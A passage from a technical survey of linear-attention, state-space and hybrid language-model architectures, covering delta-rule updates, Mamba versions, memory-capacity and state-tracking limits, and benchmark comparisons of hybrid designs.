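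However, KDA can't remove a single association by decay alone, because most keys use many channels and everything stored in a channel decays together.

The decays also carry information about order, because an older write has passed through more of them. Kimi K3 relies on this and has no separate signal for token position, even in its softmax layers.

In *Erase-then-Delta Attention*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), the layer can erase under one key and write under another. Before the usual correction, it weakens whatever the memory returns for a learned erase key $e_t$. Erasing (1, 0) completely from the state (4.92, 2.56) would leave (0, 2.56), so the first key would return 0. The value returned for the second key would drop to 2.05, because the two keys overlap. In the trained model, erase and write keys were close to perpendicular, with an average overlap of about 0.1. In modest-scale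 tests of their own method, Li and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team, found that it performed best among the update rules they compared, in a dense model with 2.5 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 25 billion.

Other designs let the memory grow slowly as the text gets longer. Tan and colleagues describe Log-Linear Attention, which keeps separate states for stretches of text whose lengths are powers of two. After 15 tokens, the states cover stretches of 8, 4, 2 and 1 tokens, with the shortest stretch being the most recent. This keeps recent text in finer detail and takes little extra memory, since a million tokens need at most 20 states.

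### From S4 to Mamba

State-space models come from the mathematics of signals and control. They start with a state $h$ that changes continuously under an input $x$ and produces an output $y$:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = A\,h + B\,x, \qquad y = C\,h$$

$A$ determines how the state evolves by itself, $B$ how the input enters it, and $C$ how the layer reads it. Text arrives in discrete tokens, so the layer advances the system by a step of size $\Delta$ for each token. In Mamba's version, this gives

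$$h_t = e^{\Delta A}\,h_{t-1} + \Delta B\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C\,h_t$$

In 2022, Gu, Goel and Ré published S4, which made such layers practical for long sequences. They usually initialised $A$ with HiPPO, a construction that makes the state hold the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the input so far. A larger state therefore describes the past in more detail. Training then adjusts the matrices.

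S4 applies the same matrices at every position, so an input's influence depends only on how long ago it arrived. Suppose the state is a single number that halves at each step before the new input is added, and the output is the state itself. Inputs of 4, 0 and 2 then produce outputs of 4, 2 and 3. Weighting the latest input by 1, the one before by 0.5 and the one before that by 0.25, then adding the results, gives the same outputs. This operation is a convolution, which hardware can compute for all positions at once. S4 can therefore train as a convolution and generate text as a recurrence.

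The fixed weights are a disadvantage for language because a name and a comma fade at the same rate. In Mamba, Gu and Dao made $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ depend on the current token. The step size $\Delta$ controls both how much of the old state the layer keeps and how much weight it gives the token. With $A = -1$, a step of 0.01 keeps 99 per cent of the state and gives the token a weight of 0.01, so the layer nearly ignores the token. A step of 3 keeps 5 per cent and gives the token a weight of 3.

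An input's influence now depends on all the tokens that follow it, so Mamba can't use a fixed convolution. It uses a parallel scan instead. A step that multiplies the state by $a_1$ and adds $b_1$, followed by one that multiplies it by $a_2$ and adds $b_2$, has the same effect as a single step:

$$a_2(a_1 h + b_1) + b_2 = (a_2 a_1)\,h + (a_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

The hardware can combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine those pairs, and so on. A million steps take about 20 rounds of combining, and about 20 more to recover the states in between.

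### Mamba-2 and state-space duality

S4's transition matrix is a structured complex matrix, which Mamba reduced to real numbers on a diagonal. Mamba-2 (Dao and Gu, 2024) reduced it to a single number $\alpha_t$ per head. If the input $x_t$ is a vector, the state becomes a matrix, and each step multiplies the state by $\alpha_t$ and adds an outer product of $x_t$ and $B_t$. This is linear attention with a decay gate, where $B_t$ acts as the key, $x_t$ as the value and $C_t$ as the query.

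Dao and Gu called the result state-space duality, because the same layer has two forms. One is the recurrence. The other computes all outputs at once:

$$Y = (L \odot C B^\top)\,X$$

$CB^\top$ is the table of dot products between queries and keys, as in attention. The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication with $L$, which is zero for later tokens and otherwise contains the accumulated decay. For example, the influence of token 2 on token 4 is the dot product of token 2's key and token 4's query, multiplied by $\alpha_3$, $\alpha_4$ and the weight with which token 2 entered the state. If nothing decays and all tokens enter with equal weight, $L$ contains only ones and zeros, and the formula is plain linear attention. The equivalence doesn't extend to softmax attention.

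Mamba-2's simpler transition made training faster but the layer less expressive. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *Mamba-3* that Mamba-2 performs worse than Mamba-1 when both use the same resources for inference.

### Training in chunks

A recurrence looks badly suited to graphics processors, which are fast when they can do many operations at once. Long short-term memory (LSTM), the leading recurrent design before the Transformer, had this problem because it computes its gates from the current token and its own previous output, and passes the results through nonlinear functions. The gates at step 1,000 therefore depend on the output of step 999, which depends on step 998. No simple formula combines two such steps into one, so a sequence of a million tokens needs a million steps in order, although developers could process many sequences in parallel.

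The layers in this section avoid both obstacles. They compute their gates, keys and values from the layer's input, which is available for all positions during training, and each update is linear in the old state. Besides the scan, this allows chunked training, which uses both forms of the layer. The program cuts the sequence into chunks of, say, 128 tokens. For plain linear attention, if $S_0$ is the state at the start of a chunk, the output at position $t$ inside it is

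$$o_t = S_0\,q_t + \sum_{i \le t} v_i\,(k_i \cdot q_t)$$

where the sum covers only tokens in the same chunk. The first term reads everything before the chunk from the state. The second is a small piece of attention without the softmax, and the hardware computes it for the whole chunk in a few matrix multiplications. The program then updates the state once and moves on, so a million tokens take about 7,800 sequential state updates.

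Chunking increases the total arithmetic. By Lahoti and colleagues' counts, a Mamba-2 head with a 128 × 128 state needs about 131,000 operations per token in chunks, compared with about 82,000 token by token. Chunking is still much faster because graphics processors have dedicated circuits for matrix multiplication. The total arithmetic still grows linearly with sequence length, and at a million tokens it is about 2,000 times smaller than that of a full-attention head of the same width.

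The delta rule needs an extra step, since each write depends on what earlier writes in the same chunk have left in the memory. With $u_t$ as the correction that the layer writes under key $k_t$, and no decay,

$$u_t = \beta_t\left(v_t - S_0 k_t - \sum_{i<t} u_i\,(k_i \cdot k_t)\right)$$

This is a set of linear equations in which each unknown depends only on earlier ones, and standard routines solve it quickly for a whole chunk. In the worked example, with both tokens in one chunk and an empty starting state, $u_1 = 3$ and $u_2 = 5 - 3 \times 0.6 = 3.2$, as before.

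KDA's separate decays can cause numerical problems because the chunked computation divides by accumulated decay factors. When a channel's accumulated factor is close to zero, the result is too large for the hardware's number format. According to SGLang, Kimi K3 therefore keeps every factor above about 0.007, so the whole computation can run as ordinary matrix multiplication.

### Mamba-3 and the cost of decoding

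Chunks help in training and prefill, where many tokens are available together. In decoding, the processor has to load the whole state from memory for each new token and does very little arithmetic with it. Lahoti and colleagues put the ratio at about 2.5 operations per byte moved. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 295 per byte in matrix multiplication, so most of its arithmetic capacity is idle during decoding.

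An optional variant of Mamba-3 uses this idle capacity by adding read and write channels. Instead of one key–value pair, each token writes $R$ pairs into the same state, and the layer reads it with $R$ queries:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1} + \sum_{r=1}^{R} v_t^{(r)} k_t^{(r)\top}$$

The formula leaves out Mamba-3's other changes. The state stays the same size, so memory traffic barely grows. With $R = 4$ and a state size of 128, one decoding step took 0.179 milliseconds, compared with 0.156 for the single-channel version and 0.203 for Mamba-2. Training the layer takes about twice as long. The extra channels lowered the loss at every model size tested, up to 1.5 billion parameters, even though Lahoti and colleagues narrowed the feed-forward layers to keep the parameter counts equal.

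All versions of Mamba-3 have two further changes. Each update uses the previous token's input as well as the current token's, which replaces a small convolution that most other recent recurrent layers need. The state can also rotate as well as shrink, which helps with some kinds of state tracking. In tests with 440 million parameters, the changes together let Mamba-3 match Mamba-2's performance with a state half the size.

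Lahoti and colleagues also timed their 1.5-billion-parameter models against Llama-3.2-1B, a Transformer of similar size:

| Time relative to Llama-3.2-1B | 512 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3, prefill only | 1.96 | 1.93 | 1.33 |
| Mamba-3, prefill and decoding | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

At 16,384 tokens, the single-channel Mamba-3 was about seven times faster than Llama overall, but its prefill was a third slower. The slower prefill is plausible for models this small, because with vectors of width 2,048, attention's comparisons take more computation than the rest of a Transformer layer only beyond about 16,000 to 33,000 tokens. The comparison also depends on software, since Llama ran on a highly optimised serving program. The fixed-size state therefore helps decoding, where it removes the growing cache, at much shorter lengths than it helps prefill.

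## What a fixed-size memory cannot do

A fixed-size memory has three separate limits. It can hold only so much information, its update rule can track only certain kinds of change, and a layer that uses it does too little arithmetic on long inputs for some tasks. Enlarging the memory mainly helps with the first limit. Transformers also have trouble tracking step-by-step changes, even though their cache grows with the input.

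### How much a state can hold

A state of $b$ bits can take at most $2^b$ different values. If there are more possible inputs than that, some must produce the same state, and the model will continue them identically. A 128 × 128 state with 16 bits per number holds 262,144 bits. A token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries 17 bits, so the state can store at most about 15,400 such tokens.

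Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, used this counting argument to prove a bound on copying. Once the input has ended, the copy depends only on the state, so a model with $2^b$ states can produce at most $2^b$ different copies. A vocabulary of $D$ tokens allows $D^L$ strings of length $L$. For a random string, therefore,

$$P(\text{exact copy}) \le \frac{2^b}{D^L}$$

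At 15,421 tokens, one more than the memory in the example can hold, the probability of an exact copy is at most 1 in 8,192. Each additional token divides that upper limit by 131,072.

A Transformer avoids this bound because its cache grows with the input. Jelassi and colleagues also proved that a two-layer Transformer can copy long random strings almost without error, with a width that only has to grow with the logarithm of the string's length. It finds where the last few tokens it wrote appear in the input, then outputs the token that follows them.

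For large models, the counting bound is loose. Kimi K3's 434 MB of recurrent state could in principle hold about 200 million random tokens. Ordinary text needs fewer bits than random tokens. At a loss of 2 nats per token, ideal compression takes about 2.9 bits per token, so even the single 128 × 128 state could hold about 91,000 tokens. In practice, models fail well before they run out of bits, because overlapping keys interfere and the model has to learn to use the space well.

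### Copying and recall in experiments

Jelassi and colleagues trained Transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of letters. For strings of up to 300 letters, the Transformers needed about 100 times fewer examples than Mamba. When the training strings had at most 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the test strings were longer than that. A Transformer with a position signal designed for the task copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly. Three hundred random letters hold only about 1,400 bits, so Mamba probably had trouble learning to copy the string rather than storing it.

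In another test, Mamba had to find a short sequence in a text and output what followed it. When that sequence was given after the text, Mamba did poorly on inputs longer than those in training. When it was given before the text, Mamba handled longer inputs perfectly, because it could ignore everything that didn't match. A recurrent model therefore does better when the question comes before the document.

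The gap also appeared in pretrained language models. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of Transformers trained on the same data, at sizes up to 2.8 billion parameters. The smallest Pythia model (410 million parameters) was better than the largest Mamba at looking up a number in a phone book with at least 70 entries. Yet Mamba generally predicted text slightly better than Pythia models of the same size. Shuffling the words of a passage, which makes it harder to compress, hurt Mamba's copying more than Pythia's.

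Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, measured how much associative recall matters in ordinary text. Associative recall means returning the value that was paired with a given key earlier in the input. If a passage has already mentioned "Tim Rice", a model that reads "Tim" again should predict "Rice". To find such cases automatically, they selected tokens that completed a word pair repeated in the passage but rare in the training data. These tokens made up 6.4 per cent of the total but accounted for 82 per cent of the average difference between attention and the alternatives.

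The table gives their results for models of about 360 million parameters as perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Lower is better.

| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |

On recall tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters did better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion. The competing models had passed earlier recall tests, which used small vocabularies and only one question per input. Arora and colleagues therefore designed a harder test with many key–value pairs and many questions. Attention solved it with vectors of width 64 at every input length from 64 to 512 tokens, while the competing models needed a width at least equal to the number of tokens.

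Besides a shortage of memory, they pointed to the filters that Hyena and similar models use to combine tokens. These filters are fixed after training, so the models can't easily adjust to the distance between a key and its repetition. Mamba and the delta-rule models compute their updates from the input, which removes this second limitation.

More recent recurrent models still have a recall gap. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Complex KDA*, trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, some with only Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) and others with one full-attention layer for every three KDA layers. On nine tests of common sense and language understanding, the two kinds scored almost the same on average, 54.1 per cent for pure KDA and 53.9 per cent for the mixture. On tests that require finding information in a supplied text, the mixture did better:

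| Recall test | KDA only | KDA with full attention |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a paragraph) | 38.2% | 42.7% |
| SWDE (facts from web pages) | 49.6% | 64.8% |
| FDA (facts from regulatory documents) | 30.4% | 64.8% |

General benchmarks can therefore miss a large difference in recall. The comparison does not include a model that uses only full attention, and it does not show whether the gap shrinks in much larger models.

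### Following changes step by step

State tracking means keeping an exact account of something that changes step by step, and it may need very little memory. Checking whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, a task called parity, needs only one bit. Yet Grazzi, Siems and colleagues proved in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) that most of the linear recurrent models then in use couldn't solve parity for inputs of arbitrary length.

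Suppose the state is a single number $h$. A zero in the input leaves it unchanged, and a one replaces it with $ah + b$. A run of ones then has these effects:

- With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 1$, the state goes 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on towards 10. The steps get smaller until the number format can't represent them, and the layer loses count.
- With $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, the state counts the ones. In 16-bit floating point, however, adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048 again. A later part of the network would also have to learn to tell large odd numbers from large even ones.
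- With $a = -1$ and $b = 1$, the state alternates between 1 and 0 for as long as the input lasts, which solves parity exactly.

Mamba can't use the last solution because it multiplies its state by $e^{\Delta A}$, which is always positive. The ordinary delta rule has the same problem because it multiplies the part of the state along the key by $1 - \beta$, which is between 0 and 1, and leaves the rest unchanged. These multipliers are the eigenvalues of the update matrix. Grazzi and colleagues showed that, with finite precision and any fixed number of layers, at least one layer needs a negative or complex eigenvalue.

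Negative multipliers aren't enough when the order of the changes matters. If three cups start in the order ABC, swapping the first two and then the last two gives BCA, while making the same swaps in the opposite order gives CAB. A layer that multiplies each number in its state by a separate factor gets the same product in either order, so it can't directly represent such shuffles.

Stacking more layers of this kind doesn't solve the problem in general. As Grazzi and colleagues recount, *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill et al., 2024) showed that state-space models with diagonal updates, like Transformers, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems in a fixed number of steps, however long the input, if they have enough gates working in parallel. Tracking arbitrary shuffles of five cups is among the hardest problems in another class,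 which most theorists believe is larger than TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no Transformer or diagonal state-space model of fixed depth can track five cups through arbitrarily long shuffles in one forward pass. Following chess moves or the execution of a program can be at least as hard.

Transformers can still track short sequences, and deeper ones can track longer sequences. A model can also write down the arrangement after each shuffle and read it back, which gives it more sequential steps. Long short-term memory networks can track any system with a finite number of states, but they train slowly on long sequences.

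### Repairs and their cost

Grazzi and colleagues allowed the multipliers to range from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. For the delta rule, this means letting $\beta$ go up to 2. At $\beta = 2$, the update reverses the sign of the part of the state along the key. With the key $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, this reflection swaps the two numbers in the state, so the layer can track swaps of two cups.

The repair adds almost no computation. On parity, it raised models trained on sequences of up to 40 tokens from chance-level to perfect scores on sequences of up to 256. Grazzi and colleagues also pretrained modified models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Training remained stable, and general language performance was comparable to that of the unmodified models. The modified DeltaNet was better at predicting code and mathematical text.

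One reflection per token is not enough for some tasks. Counting in threes within one layer, for example, requires a 120-degree rotation, which takes two reflections. DeltaProduct, which Siems and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes several delta-rule updates per token. Any rearrangement of five cups takes at most four swaps, so four updates per token are enough for a single layer to track the cups. Each update needs its own key and value, which adds computation.

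Complex KDA can rotate the state with a single delta-rule update, because it allows $\beta$ up to 2 and lets the decay of each key channel go down to −1. For example, if the state is (1, 0), decays of −1 and 1 change it to (−1, 0), and a reflection with the key $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ then changes it to (0, 1), which completes a 90-degree rotation. Four such updates return the state to the start, and other keys produce other angles. Gated DeltaNet can't do this, because it applies the same decay to every channel.

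Siems and colleagues list how many layers are sufficient for different tasks:

| Update | Parity | Counting in threes | Four cups | Five cups | Delta-rule updates per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet, $\beta$ up to 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Complex KDA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| DeltaProduct with two updates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| DeltaProduct with four updates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

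If the conjecture about circuits is correct, models with the repaired updates are theoretically more expressive than Transformers on the shuffled-cups task. This qualifies the 2025 conclusion by Fichtl and colleagues that alternatives whose compute grows less than quadratically with input length do not fundamentally surpass Transformers in theoretical expressivity.

Training may not find a solution even when the model can represent it. Siems and colleagues trained one-layer models on sequences of up to 32 shuffles. Complex KDA tracked three cups well on much longer sequences, but its accuracy with four cups fell on long sequences, even in the best of three runs. In theory, one layer can also track the 60 rearrangements of five cups that take an even number of swaps. Standard training didn't find this solution, and a smaller model learned it only when it started close to a solution worked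 out by hand.

With this repair, Complex KDA still runs at 96 to 97 per cent of KDA's speed, but its benefit for ordinary language is unclear. At 1.3 billion parameters, both models scored 54.1 per cent on the general tests. Complex KDA did learn to use rotations, mostly in its first two layers, but Siems and colleagues don't yet know what the rotations do there. The better update rule by itself also did little for recall. On the FDA test, for example, Complex KDA scored 31.5 per cent, compared with 30.4 for KDA.

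### Tasks that need quadratic time

Some tasks may need more arithmetic than a linear-time model performs in one pass, regardless of its state size or update rule. The proofs of this rely on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, an unproven assumption about logical formulas.

The hypothesis concerns formulas with $m$ yes-or-no variables, made of clauses that each list up to $k$ conditions. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of the variables satisfies at least one condition in every clause. Trying all assignments takes about $2^m$ steps. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm does substantially better once clauses can be long: for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a clause length $k$ for which no algorithm can solve all such formulas in $2^{(1-\varepsilon)m}$ steps.

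The link to quadratic time comes from splitting the $m$ variables into two halves and listing the $N = 2^{m/2}$ possible assignments for each half. The formula has a solution exactly when an assignment from the first list and one from the second together satisfy every clause. If an algorithm could always find such a pair in $N^{2-\varepsilon}$ steps, it would solve the formula in about $2^{(1-\varepsilon/2)m}$ steps and refute the hypothesis. With 40 variables, each list has about a million entries, and there are about a trillion pairs.

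An algorithm is truly subquadratic if its running time is $N^{2-\varepsilon}$ for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. Fichtl and colleagues cite two tasks that no truly subquadratic algorithm can solve if the hypothesis is true. One is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Backurs and Indyk published the proof for this task in 2018. The other is document similarity, such as finding the most similar pair in a large collection. Alman and Yu gave a proof for this task in 2025.

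These bounds apply to linear attention, state-space models and sliding windows, but not to DeepSeek Sparse Attention, whose indexer still compares every pair of tokens. Quadratic time is necessary for these tasks but not sufficient, so full attention may still fail at them. A model that writes out a long calculation can use more computing time than a single pass allows.

The bounds may matter little for ordinary text because they concern the hardest possible inputs. The proofs construct strings that encode difficult formulas, and people rarely write such strings. Two drafts of the same document are much easier to compare, since known edit-distance algorithms take time roughly proportional to the length times the number of differences. For drafts of a million characters with 1,000 differences, that is about a billion steps instead of a trillion. Many uses also need only an approximate answer.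 Finding one clause in a contract takes a single scan, so this hypothesis doesn't explain a model's failure to find it.

### Can linear layers replace full attention?

Many recent models mix linear layers with some full attention. Ye, He and colleagues (2026) asked how far additional linear layers can make up for missing full-attention layers in *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*. Their main task is a chain of lookups. For example, a prompt might list the country of each city, then the city of each office, then the office of each employee, and end with a question about which country one employee works in. The model has to answer immediately, without writing down the office or the city.

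The order of the lists makes this hard for a recurrent layer. It processes the list of countries before the relevant city is known, so it has to store the whole list. A full-attention layer can look back at the list once the city is known, but each lookup depends on the result of the one before.

Ye and colleagues proved that a hybrid with $L-1$ full-attention layers must fail at a chain of $L$ lookups on sufficiently long inputs, even if up to $2^{3L^2}$ linear layers follow each full-attention layer. A network with $L+1$ full-attention layers can succeed. For two lookups, a hybrid with one full-attention layer followed by 4,096 linear layers fails, while three full-attention layers are enough. The result covers any layer that updates a fixed-size state, regardless of the update rule, so the repairs for state tracking don't help.

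The proof compares how much information full-attention and linear layers can move between parts of the prompt. In a full-attention layer, every token can collect its own information from all earlier parts, so the total grows with the length of the input. A linear layer passes along only its fixed-size state. Ye and colleagues show that many different versions of the first list then leave the last token with the same information, so the model must give the same answer to all of them, although the correct answers differ.

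The theorem requires extraordinarily long inputs. If $H$ is the number of heads, $d$ their width and $p$ the bits per number, the prompt length $n$ must satisfy

$$n \ge (Hdp)^{2^{4L+2}}$$

For two lookups, the exponent is 1,024. A layer with 64 heads of width 128 and 16-bit numbers has $Hdp = 131{,}072$, so the prompt would need at least $2^{17{,}408}$ tokens, which has more than 5,000 digits. The theorem therefore shows a difference in principle and does not predict failures at a million tokens. Ye and colleagues call the task theoretical and say its practical implications need testing.

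Even in principle, the result restricts hybrids only modestly. The limit depends on the number of full-attention layers, not their share of the total. For a hybrid with 15 such layers, the theorem rules out only chains of 16 or more lookups in one forward pass. The limit also disappears if the model writes down intermediate results. Chen and colleagues proved in 2025 that even a one-layer Transformer can then solve the task. The hierarchy also doesn't apply to every task, because suitable linear layers can track shuffles that full attention probably can't.

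Ye and colleagues also studied sparse attention that selects blocks by their summaries, as Native Sparse Attention does. In their test, called 2-Sum, the model receives a list of numbers and must determine, for each one, whether it and any earlier number add up to a multiple of a fixed number $M$. A single full-attention layer can do this with one head of width 3, but a single block-sparse layer needs summaries whose size grows with the number of tokens in a block, because any number in the block might be the one that completes the sum.

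This bound is much closer to practical sizes, but current designs can meet it. If $M$ is about a million, each number takes 20 bits, and a block of 128 numbers takes about 2,560 bits. One compressed entry in DeepSeek-V4 has 512 numbers, or 8,192 bits at 16 bits each. The proof covers only one layer and only selection by block summaries, so it doesn't apply to an indexer that scores every token separately.

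## Hybrid models: controlled comparisons and released systems

A hybrid model keeps some layers of full or sparse attention and replaces the rest with layers that need less memory and computation, usually linear attention, a state-space model or a sliding window. The attention layers still store keys and values for every token, so the model can look up details that a fixed-size memory has lost. Many hybrids have three linear layers for each layer of full attention. In the earlier 60-layer example, 15 layers would keep a cache, and a million tokens would take about 61 GB instead of 246 GB. Those 15 layers still compare every pair of tokens, so the hybrid reduces attention's arithmetic by at most a factor of four, however long the input.

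### How the two kinds of layer share a lookup

Zeng, Feng and Chen showed in *Who Asks, Who Answers* (November 2026) that the linear layers in hybrid models help the attention layers with retrieval by building the query that attention uses.

In one experiment, hybrid models received a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and had to give the value of one key. The models came from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, which uses Gated DeltaNet, and IBM's Granite 4.0-H family, which uses Mamba-2. To find where the lookup happens, the researchers cut the network off after each layer in turn. Qwen3.5-9B has 32 layers, eight of which use full attention. The shortened model did no better than guessing until it included the fifth full-attention layer. Adding that layer produced two thirds of the full model's advantage over guessing.

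They then ran pairs of prompts with the same list but different questions. In each pair, they copied only the final-token output of the three linear layers just before that attention layer from the first prompt into the second. The model then answered the first prompt's question in 99 of 100 pairs. Copying the output of any other group of linear layers had no effect. Copying only the three layers' recurrent state, as it stood before the final token, worked equally often.

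In a further test, Zeng and colleagues computed the attention query without those three linear layers, and the attention layer put most weight on the right entry in only about half of the prompts. It still did so in every prompt when they computed the keys without them. So the recurrent state only has to store which key the question is about, which fits easily in a small memory. The list, which in a real document might be far too long for the state, stays in the KV cache.

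This division of labour doesn't depend on one update rule. In Granite 4.0-7B, two groups of Mamba-2 layers prepare the query. Zeng and colleagues replaced each group with the corresponding one from Qwen3.5-9B and fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' vectors. Retrieval accuracy was 94 per cent, compared with zero when they removed the groups without replacing them.

Some models can retrieve the answer without the layers that normally build the query. Removing those layers from Qwen3.5-9B left accuracy at 100 per cent on the main version of the test, because later attention layers recovered the answer. Removing the first group of linear layers destroyed retrieval, but a linear map applied to each token separately restored it completely. For this task, then, the first group only needs to pass on each token's identity. The map raised perplexity on ordinary text from 10.6 to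 44.7, so it cannot replace the group in general. The test also used a list of only eight short pairs, which is much easier than a long document, and larger models spread the work over several groups of layers.

### How many attention layers are enough

The best hybrid design depends on what a developer measures. Wang and colleagues trained 72 models, half with 340 million parameters and half with 1.3 billion. They tried six kinds of linear attention layer, with ratios of linear to full attention from 24:1 to 3:1. They also tested purely linear models and a Transformer baseline.

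At 1.3 billion parameters, the ratio hardly affected scores on general language tests, where most models averaged between 0.55 and 0.57. It strongly affected scores on RULER, which tests whether a model can find, trace and combine information in its input. Purely linear models scored between about 0.1 and 0.35. At a ratio of 3:1, most kinds of hybrid approached or passed the Transformer's score of about 0.42. Wang and colleagues recommend ratios between 3:1 and 6:1, which shrink the cache by a factor of four to seven.

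The kind of linear layer also matters, and how well it performs on its own doesn't predict how well it works in a hybrid. Gated DeltaNet was the best purely linear design, but in hybrids, HGRN-2, which uses gated decay without the delta rule, matched it on the general tests. RetNet, whose decay is fixed, had almost no recall even after Wang and colleagues added full-attention layers. All of these models had a context of only 4,096 tokens, so the best ratio of linear to full-attention layers could differ at a million tokens.

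*Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2026), by Meta researchers, compares ratios and layouts. Its main models had about one billion parameters and a context of 8,000 tokens. The table shows results after 60 billion training tokens. Mamba layers have more parameters than attention layers, so models with more Mamba layers have fewer layers in total.

| Attention layers | Mamba layers | Loss | Average accuracy on general tests |
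|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 2.750 | 52.0% |
| 7 | 7 | 2.725 | 54.0% |
| 3 | 10 | 2.733 | 54.0% |
| 2 | 11 | 2.735 | 53.3% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.741 | 53.1% |
| 0 | 13 | 2.758 | 52.3% |

Every hybrid did better than both pure designs, even the one with a single attention layer. An equal mix of Mamba and attention layers had the lowest loss, but Bae and colleagues suggest about five Mamba layers per attention layer to balance loss against speed. The version with two attention layers needs 43 MiB of cache at 8,000 tokens, compared with 256 MiB for the Transformer.

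The position of the attention layers also matters. The hybrids were consistently worse with an attention layer at the very front, and they worked best with attention layers in the middle of the network. Attention layers near the front spread their weight almost evenly over all tokens. Bae and colleagues suspect that this broad averaging conflicts with Mamba's focus on nearby text, but they haven't tested the explanation directly.

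Hybrids can also mix the two operations within one layer. In the parallel design of Bae and colleagues, half the heads in some layers use attention and the other half use Mamba. They compared this design with alternating layers and with a Transformer at equal training compute. Hybrids need less arithmetic per token, so they trained on 72 or 73 billion tokens while the Transformer trained on 60 billion. The parallel hybrid reached a loss of 2.709 and an accuracy of 54.9 per cent, against 2.716 and 54.0 per cent for alternating layers.

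The designs differed more clearly in retrieval tests. After training on summaries of government reports, pure Mamba scored 13.1, the Transformer 20.6, the alternating hybrid 19.6 and the parallel hybrid 20.8. In needle tests, both hybrids found facts in inputs up to about 1.5 times the training length, while the Transformer failed almost completely beyond 8,000 tokens. It failed mainly because its position signals don't carry over to longer inputs without adjustment, so the result is weak evidence of how the designs compare within the training length.

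### Larger tests of Kimi Delta Attention

The most ambitious published comparison with full attention is *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Moonshot AI's Kimi team. The team trained a hybrid with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. It has three layers of Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) for each layer of multi-head latent attention (MLA). The baseline used MLA in every layer and the same training recipe.

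Zhang and colleagues report that the hybrid outperformed the baseline on all evaluated tasks, with short and long inputs and after reinforcement learning. Its KV cache was up to 75 per cent smaller, as expected, since only a quarter of the layers keep one. At one million tokens, it generated text up to six times faster. The speedup can exceed fourfold because a smaller cache also frees memory to process more requests together.

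On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, *Kimi Linear* reports scores of 47.2 for full attention, 47.9 for a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet and 51.0 for the hybrid with KDA. Most of the improvement therefore came from the better linear layer. Replacing three quarters of the attention layers with Gated DeltaNet changed the score little, which is still useful given the savings.

The Kimi team was testing its own design, but the Russian company Yandex has since also found that KDA outperformed Gated DeltaNet. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, Yandex's Alice AI team (2026) replaced Gated DeltaNet with KDA in hybrids with 5 to 15 billion parameters. The change lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised scores by 5 points on MMLU-Pro, 2 to 6 on mathematics, and 2 to 4 on information extraction and educational tasks.

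Yandex also tested its architectural changes together by training versions of its model on 2 trillion tokens each. Replacing Alibaba's Qwen3-Next design with its own, which includes KDA, raised the average benchmark score from 66.95 to 68.61 per cent. An earlier change to the training data had raised the score by more than twice as much, from 63.03 to 66.95 per cent. The average mathematics score fell slightly with the new architecture, despite the gains in the smaller tests.

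These experiments are also a reason not to rely on small differences in loss. When the Alice AI team ranked models by their loss on held-out training documents, the agreement score with the ranking by benchmark scores was only 42 per cent. It was 94 per cent when the team measured loss on a selected set of code instead.

None of Yandex's tests included a full-attention baseline, so the claim that a KDA hybrid beats full attention still rests mainly on Moonshot's own comparison. Many hybrids, including Kimi K3, also leave position signals out of their attention layers, which complicates such comparisons. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026) found that a model using only full attention also improves if some of its layers have no position signal. Part of a hybrid's advantage over an ordinary Transformer could therefore come from removing position signals,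 which doesn't require linear attention.

### Sliding windows as an alternative

Some hybrid models, including Google's Gemma 4, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2, combine full attention with sliding-window attention instead of a recurrent memory. The full-attention layers then handle all long-range retrieval.

Liu and colleagues compared sliding-window hybrids with linear-attention hybrids in models with 376 million to one billion parameters. Each model had three sliding-window or linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer, and the windows covered 128 tokens. The models first trained on 50 billion tokens in sequences of about 4,000 tokens. At this stage, the sliding-window hybrids did better on inputs longer than the training sequences, while the linear-attention hybrids did better on inputs up to that length.

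After another 5 billion tokens of training, in sequences of 32,000 tokens, the linear-attention hybrids did better on long inputs than the sliding-window hybrids. The patterns that the sliding-window hybrids had learned on short text didn't adapt well to longer text, although wider windows reduced the problem. Claims that sliding windows beat linear attention may be true for models that must handle longer inputs than they trained on. Developers who train at the full intended length have less reason to choose sliding windows for accuracy.

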